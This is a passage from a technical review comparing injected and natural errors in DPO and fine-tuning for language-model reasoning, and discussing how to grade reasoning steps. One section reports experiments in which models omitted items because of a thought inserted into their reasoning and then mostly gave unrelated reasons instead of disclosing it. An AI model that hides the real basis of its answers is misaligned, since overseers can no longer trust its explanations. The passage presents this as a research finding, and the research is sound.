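The way DPO works strengthens the case for natural errors. Suppose a model has worked out that there are 72 pens. It then multiplies by the price 95% of the time, adds the price 4% of the time, and multiplies by a random number such as 417 once in a million attempts. If training lowers the log-probability of either wrong step by 5 nats, the margin widens by 5 and the loss falls equally in both cases. This cuts the rate of the addition error from 4% to about 0.03%, but makes no visible difference for the random number. Training against a mistake the model almost never makes can therefore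 reduce the loss without improving the model, unless it also reduces other mistakes.

A study of arithmetic and Sudoku suggests that injected errors may not avoid this problem even when they closely copy the model's own mistakes.

### Correcting injected and natural errors

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used supervised fine-tuning, not DPO, to teach models to notice a mistake and correct it at once. The idea came from self-driving cars. A model trained only on perfect driving can drift towards the edge of the lane because it has never seen how to get back. In one project, developers shifted the camera's position at random during training and taught the model to steer back.

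The researchers used three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families. The tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers and completing a 4-by-4 Sudoku. The Sudoku solutions contained only "naked single" moves, which fill a cell that has just one possible number left. For each model and task, the researchers trained one version on correct traces only and another on a mixture in which a fifth of the traces contained injected errors. Each injected error was followed by an acknowledgement of the mistake and then the correct step. The researchers excluded the wrong steps from the loss, so the model learned to write the acknowledgement and the correction but not the error.

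To design the injector, the researchers studied the mistakes models made after training on correct traces. Half of the errors injected into additions were wrong carries, and the rest changed digits or added a small random number. In Sudoku, half of the injected errors were invalid moves, and the other half filled a cell that still had more than one possible number.

For multiplication, the researchers also measured how well the injector matched natural errors. They took 100 traces in which a model had made a mistake and, for each, used the injector to produce 10,000 wrong versions of the same step. The model's exact error appeared at least once in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama. For 70% of Qwen's errors, the injector produced the exact mistake more than 15% of the time. The researchers did not run this test for Sudoku.

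They then cut traces off just after the first error and had the models that were trained on injected errors continue them. A model counted as recognising the error if its next step acknowledged a mistake, and as correcting it if the step after that was right. The natural errors came from the version of the same model trained only on correct traces, so they were not strictly the tested model's own.

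| Model and task | Measure | Injected errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | Recognition | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Correction | 99% | 40% |
| Gemma, multiplication | Recognition | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | Recognition | 94% | 8% |

Training on injected errors raised accuracy on multiplication by less than five points for every model. On Sudoku, Qwen and Llama gained about 10 points, but Gemma gained nothing.

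The correction rates explain only some of these gains. Qwen already solved 92% of the multiplication problems after training on correct traces, so correcting 40% of its errors would add about three points. On Sudoku, a model that detects only 8% of its errors cannot gain 10 points by correcting them immediately. The gain must have another source, unless the model trained on injected errors made different mistakes from the related model.

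### Why a close copy was not enough

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models learned to correct injected errors but not the context-dependent errors they tend to make themselves. The coverage test shows that the injector can produce the same wrong step as the model, but not that the two kinds of error occur in the same places.

The injector chose positions at random, so on a task the model mostly solves, most injected errors replaced steps it would have got right. The model could detect such an error by comparing the step with its own answer. Natural errors occur where the model's own answer is wrong, so this comparison does not reveal them, and a second attempt is likely to produce the same result. In a quarter of the cases where Qwen failed to correct a natural multiplication error, it repeated the original mistake. Sampling at a higher temperature generally did not raise the correction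 rate. Both findings fit this explanation, but the study did not test it directly. One test would be to inject errors only at steps the model gets wrong by itself.

The researchers considered the simpler explanation that checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it. They added Sudoku because checking a move there should be much easier than finding one. The models still recognised very few of their natural errors. But this result is harder to interpret because the grading rule counts a number as an error if the cell still had another possibility, even when the number turns out to be right. Such a move need not break any visible rule. The models learned no error correction from training only on invalid moves, which suggests that many of their natural errors were premature moves of this kind.

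Wu and colleagues suggest that their results help explain the success of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. This is plausible, but they did not run reinforcement learning for comparison.

The results are also weak evidence about DPO, because the loss excluded the injected errors and so nothing in training made them less likely. In a DPO pair, the injected error would be part of the rejected trace, and the model would learn to avoid it instead of repairing it. But the same problem of location could still arise. A model could learn not to add 2 to 72 in problems where it would have multiplied anyway, and continue to choose the wrong operator in harder ones.

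### Pretraining on mistakes and retries

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) achieved large gains with similar training data in *Physics of Language Models*. They used program-generated word problems about quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in a school. All calculations are modulo 23, which keeps the arithmetic easy, so the hard part is deciding what to calculate next.

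Each step in a solution names a quantity and then calculates it. Before a step, the injector sometimes inserts an error: the name of a quantity that the model cannot calculate yet, followed by a marker that means "go back". The researchers call the probability of this the retry rate. In the pen problem, a trace might start to define the discount, go back, and define the number of pens instead.

They pretrained models from scratch on data with and without these errors, using the same number of tokens, so the models trained with errors saw fewer problems. Some test problems needed 23 operations, while the training problems needed at most 15. On these longer problems, training with errors at a retry rate of 0.5 raised accuracy from about 78% to 94%. The table gives averages across all tests, including those with easier problems.

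| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pretraining without errors | 91.8 |
| Pretraining with errors, retry rate 0.2 | 96.2 |
| Pretraining with errors, retry rate 0.5 | 97.5 |
| Pretraining without errors, then low-rank fine-tuning at retry rate 0.2 | 85.2 to 92.9 |
| Pretraining without errors, then full training at retry rate 0.2 | 96.9 |

The models did not learn to make mistakes. At a retry rate of 0.2, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Leaving the wrong text out of the loss made almost no difference, so the fact that Wu and colleagues left it out probably doesn't explain their weaker results.

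The amount of training might explain the difference in results. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, low-rank fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones, helped little and was often harmful. Full training on the retry data worked, but it doubled the total number of training tokens. They regard it as continued pretraining and conclude that models should learn to correct errors during pretraining. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned existing models for 10,000 updates of four traces each, which may have been too little.

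The injected errors also matched the models' main weakness. An earlier part of the same series, also titled *Physics of Language Models* (2024), found that models trained on correct solutions to these problems made most of their mistakes by treating a quantity as necessary or ready to calculate when it wasn't. Wu and colleagues had also matched natural errors closely, at least for multiplication, so matching the type of error can't fully explain the difference.

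Natural errors were also hard to detect in these word problems. Ye and colleagues trained a probe on a model's internal activations to predict whether the model could calculate the quantity it had just named. The probe was right 99% of the time overall, but only about 60% when the model had just made a mistake. Making the model retry whenever the probe reported an error raised accuracy on one of the hardest sets only from 78% to 80%.

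A third difference is how the model has to correct an error. In the word problems, the wrong step stops before any calculation, so it leaves no wrong number behind and the model only has to pick a different quantity. In multiplication, the model has to redo a calculation it has just got wrong, and ruling out one result leaves many others possible. However, Ye and colleagues did not measure how often their models corrected natural errors, so some of the improvement could come from the models making fewer of them.

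Their tests of errors that are easier to generate are more encouraging for injection. One version moved the name of a quantity from a later step to an earlier one, without checking whether the model could already calculate it. At a retry rate of 0.1, this gave an average accuracy of 95.5%, compared with 94.9% for guaranteed errors. Choosing any unused quantity from the question worked less well, with a best average of 93.5%. Ye and colleagues think that errors taken from later steps work because they teach the model not to skip ahead. But at a retry rate of 0.5, the average for these errors fell to 74.6%, while guaranteed errors gave their best result. An approximate injector may therefore help at a low retry rate but do serious harm at a high one.

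### Synthetic and sampled mistakes about sound

In their audio work, Kim and colleagues directly compare synthetic and sampled wrong traces under DPO. They made the synthetic traces by giving an 80-billion-parameter language model the question, the correct trace and answer, and a detailed written description of the recording. The model then wrote a wrong trace of similar length and format, based on mishearing or misinterpreting some detail. Human judges considered 77% of these mistakes plausible, although two judges of the same trace agreed only 66% of the time.

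The researchers collected natural mistakes by sampling answers from the original audio model and keeping the wrong ones. From 50,000 questions, one round of sampling gave 4,100 wrong traces with a successful correction, compared with 31,400 from the synthetic method. A second round added 4,300, but 1,800 of these covered the same questions as the first. Sampling produces a usable trace only when the model gets the answer wrong and also writes out its reasoning, which it does not always do.

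Training began with supervised fine-tuning and continued with DPO on 60,000 pairs, divided equally among three types:

| Pair type | Chosen trace | Rejected trace |
|---|---|---|
| Short contrast | A correct trace | A wrong trace |
| Refinement contrast | A correct trace followed by further checking | A wrong trace |
| Correction contrast | A wrong trace followed by a correction | The same wrong trace |

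Fine-tuning on the wrong traces and their corrections lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.9 points on the three benchmarks, but the same data helped when Kim and colleagues used it for DPO.

Shared openings cancel in DPO, which can explain the difference. Both traces in a correction pair begin with the same wrong reasoning, so DPO only compares correcting the mistake with committing to the wrong answer. Fine-tuning also teaches the model to write the mistake.

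To measure how much the correction pairs contributed, the researchers ran an ablation that replaced them with more of the other two types, keeping the total at 60,000. The MMAU and MMAR benchmarks cover speech, music and other sounds, while MMSU covers only speech.

| Training | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 76.3 | 62.2 | 65.0 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO, all three pair types | 78.2 | 63.7 | 66.0 |
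| Fine-tuning and DPO, no correction pairs | 78.3 | 62.2 | 64.4 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO, sampled wrong traces | 77.9 | 63.7 | 65.8 |

Without correction pairs, which teach recovery from an error, DPO gave no improvement on MMAR and slightly lowered the score on MMSU. The whole gain on those two benchmarks therefore seems to depend on these pairs. On MMAU, the other pairs were enough.

The source of the wrong traces made little difference under DPO. Synthetic traces gave scores 0.3 points higher on MMAU and 0.2 higher on MMSU, and the scores were equal on MMAR. These differences are too small to show that either source is better, although Kim and colleagues conclude that synthetic traces generally work better.

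In a smaller fine-tuning test, synthetic traces led by 1.7 points on MMAU and 1.9 on MMAR but trailed by 1.1 on MMSU. This is weak evidence in their favour, because including correction traces from either source lowered scores on MMAU and MMAR compared with leaving them out.

### Whether the sampled errors were still natural

Kim and colleagues also measured how likely each kind of wrong trace was under the model. They report the average negative log-probability per token, which is lower for more likely text.

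| Wrong traces | Original model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled from the original model | 0.767 | 1.615 |
| Synthetic | 2.510 | 1.948 |

The original model gave a typical token a probability of about 46% in wrong traces sampled from it and 8% in the synthetic ones. After fine-tuning, the probability fell to 20% in the sampled traces. It rose to 14% in the synthetic traces because they followed the format of the correct traces used in fine-tuning.

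So the sampled mistakes were no longer typical of the model being trained by the time DPO began. The DPO experiment compared synthetic errors with outdated natural ones, which may be why the results were so close. A fairer test of natural errors would sample new mistakes from the fine-tuned model.

The fine-tuned model also separated correct traces from synthetic wrong ones more clearly than from sampled ones. In the short-contrast pairs, the gap was 1.233 nats per token for synthetic traces and 0.900 for sampled ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't explain the difference in performance. A larger gap could be a disadvantage, since the model already strongly favours the correct trace and may have less to learn from the pair.

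Training on synthetic mistakes taught the model to correct some of its own. In 1,132 responses, the final model gave an initial answer and then used a phrase such as "Let me listen again". The initial answer was wrong in 408 of these, and the model corrected 99 (24%). It also changed 56 of the 724 right answers (8%) to wrong ones, for a net gain of 43 correct answers. There are no matching figures for a model trained on sampled mistakes, so it is unclear whether those would have taught this skill better.

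### Two studies that favour real failures

In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) argue that synthetic rejected traces may miss realistic kinds of failure. Their example is a generic error message, which is much cruder than an error of a specific type in a worked solution.

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 2,000 GSM8K problems. The model tried each problem up to five times, stopping once it had produced both a right and a wrong solution. Pairs with a real wrong solution received 1.2 times the normal weight in the DPO loss. Real failures become harder to collect as a model improves. This model solved 83% of the test set, and at that rate five attempts will produce at least one wrong solution on no more than about 60% of problems.

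The study does not test whether the extra weight helps. It includes no run without it and no run with only synthetic rejected traces. DPO on the solutions raised accuracy from 83.1% to 86.6%, but the test had only 350 problems, so the difference of 12 correct answers could be due to chance.

The same model then judged whether its answers were right. It flagged 67.8% of its wrong answers before training and 44.7% after DPO on the solutions. Each percentage is imprecise because it comes from only about 50 to 60 wrong answers, but the drop is probably real. Training on real failures seems to have made the model less likely to flag its own mistakes. A second model, trained with DPO to judge answers, also flagged a smaller share of its errors (46.3%), but it rejected fewer right answers too.

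Lu, Zhu and Yu (2025), in *Hard Negative Sample—Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, use as rejected traces only solutions that the model produced with confidence and that look close to correct but contain a serious flaw. Their automatic verifier gives each solution six scores, for problems such as missing steps, contradictions and wrong formulas. They weight each pair according to the verifier's scores, the model's confidence and how unlikely the text is.

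On three versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, the verifier-guided method scored 1.6 to 3.0 points higher on GSM8K and 2.4 to 3.0 points higher on MATH than ordinary DPO on randomly chosen pairs. Training on random pairs lowered MATH accuracy by about a point for all three models. The results are averages over five runs with random pairs and three with selected pairs, so they are more reliable than single runs.

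The comparison shows that the choice of pairs matters, but not that real failures are better than injected ones, because no model was trained on injected errors. It also changed the selection of pairs and their weights at the same time. The two changes partly conflict, since the selection favours confident mistakes while the weights favour uncertain and unlikely ones.

It is also unclear whether the rejected traces were the trained model's own. One passage describes sampling solutions from the fine-tuned model, while another describes filtering about 600,000 existing traces in the style of DeepSeek-R1. Lu and colleagues give a reason to prefer solutions with few but serious flaws. Error injection produces such traces by design, so their result arguably supports well-made injected errors as much as natural ones.

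### What could reconcile the results

The training objective explains some of the disagreement. Wrong traces followed by corrections hurt the audio model in fine-tuning but helped it in DPO, so the failure Wu and colleagues report is weak evidence against using injected errors as rejected traces. But the objective cannot explain why Ye and colleagues succeeded where Wu and colleagues failed, since both groups trained their models to imitate corrections.

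The task is a better explanation for that difference, because a model can recover more easily when a second attempt gives it something new to use. In the word problems it can choose another quantity, and in the audio task it can attend to a different part of the recording. In multiplication it can only repeat the same calculation, and its first answer may still seem the most likely. The amount of training also differed, so we can't tell from these studies how much of the contrast comes from the task.

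Studies also differ in what they mean by "natural error". Wu and colleagues used mistakes by a related model, and Kim and colleagues used mistakes from before fine-tuning. In other comparisons, the alternatives to injected errors came from different models and might not have been wrong. Lahlou and colleagues found that random digits worked better than steps by weaker models, but some of those steps had originally been correct.

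Error counts from *SeaPO* support the suspicion that injecting errors helped because it made the rejected answers more reliably wrong. A Qwen2.5-72B judge found logical errors in 11,249 of the original rejected answers, compared with 45,815 after injection. The dataset has about 64,000 prompts, so the judge found no logical error in most of the original answers.

Lai and colleagues found that a model learns slightly better from its own correct steps than from GPT-4's. This does not settle the question either, because it concerns the chosen step rather than the rejected one.

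An experiment could separate the effect of an error's content from the effect of its location. Researchers could find steps where the current model often fails, then train a separate copy of the model with DPO on each of three sets of pairs. The rejected step would be the model's own mistake in the first set, an injected error at the same place in the second, and an injected error at a random place in the third. Comparing results from the first two sets would show whether the content of natural errors matters, and comparing the last two would show whether location does. If location mattered most, developers could sample a model's solutions to find its weak steps and then inject as many errors there as they needed.

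## Tests of whether the reasoning improves as well as the answer

Anand and colleagues conclude that training on preferences over steps produces more faithful and interpretable reasoning than training on final answers alone. By their description, the studies behind this conclusion mainly improved benchmark scores. A model can get more answers right without reasoning any better, so testing the claim requires grading the steps.

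### Right answers with flawed steps

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 204 competition problems, of which 146 have a final answer and 58 ask for a proof. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained by reinforcement learning on final answers, wrote the solutions. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience graded the solutions with access to the official ones, and each annotation went through three rounds of review by different experts. A solution counted as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps, with no logical gaps.

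| Source | Problems with a final answer | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 |

The models answered 80.1% of the problems correctly, but only 49.6% of those answers rested on sound reasoning. Guo and colleagues warn that 57.7% of the traces they sampled from OpenMathReasoning, a dataset used for fine-tuning, contain flaws. But their table gives 57.7% as the share of correct answers with sound reasoning, so they seem to have reported the sound share as the flawed share.

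Among the flawed solutions, 59.8% contained a logical fallacy and 34.1% relied on guessing, for example by spotting a pattern without proving it. Calculation errors, circular arguments and mishandled inequalities made up the remaining 6%. "Logical fallacy" covered any error that fitted no other category, but the shares still suggest that injecting wrong operators and altered numbers would miss most errors in competition mathematics.

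Newer models look much better under a different standard. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined 237 solutions to hard physics questions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with right answers, 24 contained a false step, and in only two of those did the error undermine the argument for the answer. In the other 22, the model had repaired or abandoned the faulty line of reasoning, made a mistake in a side remark, or got a number wrong without affecting the result. The paper did not count an omitted justification as an error, whereas Guo and colleagues counted logical gaps.

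Estimates of how often models are right for the wrong reasons depend heavily on what counts as a flaw. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) puts the rate at 50% to 69% for three older models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, counting every trace that scores below 0.8 on an automatic scale as flawed. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) separates serious flaws from minor ones. When Nemotron-3-Super answered problems from the 2026 AIME correctly, a panel of models found an average of 0.99 defects per trace, of which only 0.17 were fatal to the argument. When it answered incorrectly, the panel found 4.86, of which 2.31 were fatal.

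### Graders that know the answer

Expert grading is slow, so Guo and colleagues also built an automatic verifier. A language model checks each step separately, and the verifier rejects the solution if any step fails. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the checking model, the F1 score for identifying flawed solutions rose from 75.9 to 83.4. Most of that gain came from giving the model a list of error types, since it scored 82.8 with the list even when it checked each solution as a whole. Step-by-step checking helped QwQ-32B more, raising its score from 66.7 to 74.3.

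These scores are less impressive compared with a trivial baseline. A checker that rejected every solution to the 146 problems with final answers would score about 75, because 60% of those solutions were flawed. The F1 score also gives full credit for rejecting a flawed solution for the wrong reason, and PRMs and general-purpose models often get the location of the first error wrong.

Giving the grader the right answer creates another problem. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors with and without a trusted reference answer. The reference answer raised the models' balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on flawed and clean solutions, from 0.637 to 0.796. With it, the models caught 30 percentage points more of the flawed solutions with wrong answers, but 8 points fewer of those with right answers, though that drop could be due to chance.

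The researchers then showed seven of the models the same wrong solutions but labelled each solution's wrong answer as correct. The share of solutions the models flagged as wrong fell by 66 points. Even when a model had previously located the first error exactly, it now accepted the solution 55% of the time. A study that uses such a grader to test whether DPO improves reasoning may mostly be measuring answer accuracy again.

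Withholding the answer from the grader helps, but a capable grader can work it out. In one example from *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), the grader solved the problem itself, confirmed the final answer and gave full marks to a solution whose steps were in scrambled order.

### Preference pairs with two right answers

In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) studied how access to a code tool affects a model's reasoning. They assembled 1,679 competition problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient, and tested seven models on 1,000 of them. With the tool, average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3%, but the solutions omitted slightly more of the steps in the reference solutions. GPT-5, as judge, preferred the solutions written without the tool 52.4% of the time. Arithmetic errors were less common with the tool, but logical errors and unjustified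 assumptions were more common.

One problem is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran a script up to some limit, found three sets and concluded that there were no others. The answer is right, but the search does not rule out sets beyond that limit.

To correct this habit, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues built preference pairs from GPT-4.1's own solutions. For the chosen solution, they told the model to treat code results only as hints and to derive the answer mathematically. For the rejected one, the model rewrote a passage after a block of code so that it relied on the output and skipped part of the derivation, but left the code and its output unchanged. They kept a rewrite only if it preserved the intermediate and final results, and both solutions had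 to reach the correct answer.

This is a form of error injection in which the error is a missing argument rather than a false statement. Answer labels could not have produced the training signal, because both solutions in every pair would get the same label. Reinforcement learning on final answers is limited in the same way, since a model learns nothing from a GRPO group in which every answer is right. Answer labels might even encourage reliance on code, because using it raised average accuracy.

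The table shows the effect of DPO on GPT-4.1. A lower share of missing steps is better. The PRM column gives the share of solutions that a PRM judged correct.

| Version of GPT-4.1 | Final accuracy | Reference steps missing | Preferred over the untrained tool version | PRM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 24.6 | 48.1 | 54.4 | 88.6 |
| Tool, untrained | 27.0 | 49.9 | – | 85.9 |
| Tool, with the added instruction | 25.1 | 49.4 | 52.7 | 82.9 |
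| Tool, after DPO | 27.6 | 46.6 | 58.2 | 83.3 |

The accuracy gain is six problems out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. The judge's 58.2% preference for the trained model is probably real. The researchers measured reasoning only on correctly answered problems, at most about 270 here, so that figure has a standard error of roughly 3 points. The trained model also covered more of the reference steps.

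The PRM score, however, fell below those of both the untrained tool version and the version without a tool. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues write that DPO does not fully restore step-level correctness, but on this measure it restored none. The fall of 2.6 points is small enough to be sampling error. DPO therefore seems to have made the arguments more complete, with no sign that it made the individual steps more accurate. The comparison lacks a model fine-tuned on the chosen solutions alone, so some of the improvement may come from imitating them.

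*Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains models to write reasoning that a logic solver can check, which avoids relying on a judge's taste. At 4 billion parameters, the fine-tuned and DPO models solved almost the same problems. Both solved 7,213 at least once, while only the DPO model solved another 25 and only the fine-tuned model another 8. At 27 billion parameters, DPO raised the rate of verified correct results by 4.6 percentage points over fine-tuning. This is some of the best evidence that preference training can improve a model's reasoning even when the model solves few additional problems.

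Reasoning can also improve while answers get worse. In *FinTrace* (2026), which covers financial tasks with many tool calls, fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model greatly improved its intermediate reasoning, but the average rating of its final answers fell from 2.00 to 1.93. The fine-tuned model ended 43.9% of runs without reaching an answer, up from 32.1% before fine-tuning. DPO cut early endings to 5.8% and raised the rating to 2.71, but it gave no benefit at 8 billion parameters.

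### How well people find injected errors

Human readers are the usual check on automatic labels, and injected errors can be used to test those readers. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) inserted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, into each of 42 correct GPT-5 traces and verified every error by hand. Fifty participants recruited through university classes read a mix of correct and corrupted traces in six formats. The traces averaged about four steps.

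With all formats combined, participants noticed that something was wrong in 163 of 173 readings of a corrupted trace (94%). They identified the faulty step in 109 (63%), and both identified the step and classified the error correctly in only 43 (25%). They reported an error in 32 of 227 readings of a correct trace (14%).

The format made a large difference, although the sample for each format was small. With plain step-by-step reasoning, which most resembles a template trace, participants who named a step chose the right one 21 times out of 22. With a format that presents a general solution template and then applies it, they did so only 12 times out of 23.

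Suppose someone audits an injector that has produced 1,000 traces, 50 of which contain no error. At the study's rates, one reader would miss the error in about 55 of the 950 flawed traces and correctly mark about 43 of the 50 sound ones as error-free. Discarding all 98 traces that the reader thought were error-free would be worthwhile, because only about 7 sound traces would still be labelled as rejected. But the reader would estimate the injector's failure rate at 9.8%, nearly double the true rate of 5%.

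Experts also struggle to agree on where natural errors occur. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a physics solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. The researchers also asked for the type of error, but dropped that question after about three quarters of the answers fell into two categories. Human checks are therefore most useful for confirming whether a trace is right or wrong. The injector's record is probably more reliable for the location and type of an injected error, provided the edit introduced the intended error.

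### Written steps and the source of the answer

Even perfect step labels have a limit. A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects what actually determines the model's answer, and DPO does not require this. For a trace with steps $s$ and final answer $a$, the log-probability in the loss splits into two parts:

$$\log \pi_\theta(s, a \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(s \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, s)$$

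Training can make good steps more likely while the answer still depends mostly on the question $x$. The model would then write better steps without using them to reach its answer.

If an injected error is propagated through the rest of the rejected trace, DPO penalises an answer that follows correctly from the steps before it. This could train the model to rely less on its own steps.

There is good evidence that written reasoning can influence an answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a thought into each model's reasoning telling it to leave out an item it almost always included, such as Einstein. The "extreme" version of this thought gave hatred of humans as the reason, while the "plausible" version gave a milder one, such as pseudoscientific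 groups misusing Einstein's name. They then asked the model why it had left the item out.

| Model | Included the item: no hint | Extreme hint | Plausible hint | Admitted the reason: extreme hint | Plausible hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

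The inserted thought cut the item's appearance by 56 to 93 percentage points, so these traces affected the answers. Yet the models rarely gave the inserted thought as the reason and usually offered an unrelated one, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields. The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low, especially for DeepSeek-R1, because the reported total of 30,000 follow-up questions includes cases where the model had kept the item. An explicit instruction in a subjective task is a stronger influence than an ordinary calculation, so the experiment does not show that models depend on each step of their mathematics.

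Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure that dependence directly. They cut a trace of $T$ tokens off after each token $k$ and calculate the probability $p_k$ that the model would give its eventual answer at that point. The causal importance of the reasoning is the average distance between $p_k$ and the final probability $p_T$:

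$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If a model gave 108 a probability of 0.95 before writing any of the pen solution, the score would be close to zero.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks with rewards for final answers only. Accuracy generally improved, but causal importance fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. On tasks where the traces mattered little and were too vague for another model to follow, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. Supervised fine-tuning on 64 traces from a stronger model before reinforcement learning raised causal importance to about 0.4 on eight of the weakest tasks, compared with 0.05 without it. Training on good traces can therefore teach a model to rely on its reasoning, although this experiment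 used supervised fine-tuning rather than DPO.

Error injectors usually alter intermediate calculations, which may be among the least important steps. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) estimates that about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 have almost no effect on its answer, and most of these "decorative" steps are intermediate calculations. Tests like this can underestimate a step's role. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) points out that a model that uses two routes to an answer can lose one and still give the same answer. Work cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggests that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to solve the problem, so it is safer to train on problems that the model cannot solve without written steps.

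### Measurements that would show better reasoning

The most direct test is to grade the steps of natural solutions written before and after training. Graders should not know the reference answer or which model wrote the solution. Flaw rates should be compared only on problems that both versions solve, because a model that starts solving harder problems may make more mistakes on them. If the share of flawed solutions fell from 20% to 15%, an 80% chance of a statistically significant result would require about 900 graded solutions from each model.

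Counting errors by type would show what had changed. RISE's counts are the nearest example, but they cover only solutions with wrong answers, so they miss flawed reasoning that reaches a correct answer. A study would also need to report how often graders agree on an error's type, because people classified even simple injected errors poorly.

A harder test is to leave some error types out of training. Researchers could train on rejected traces with wrong operators and dropped terms, then count wrong percentage bases in the model's own solutions. If only the trained types became rarer, the model would have learned to avoid particular slips. A fall in the untrained type would suggest a broader improvement if it was larger than the fall in a model fine-tuned only on the same correct traces. Measuring the steps' causal importance before and after training would show whether the model relies on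 the better steps to reach its answer.
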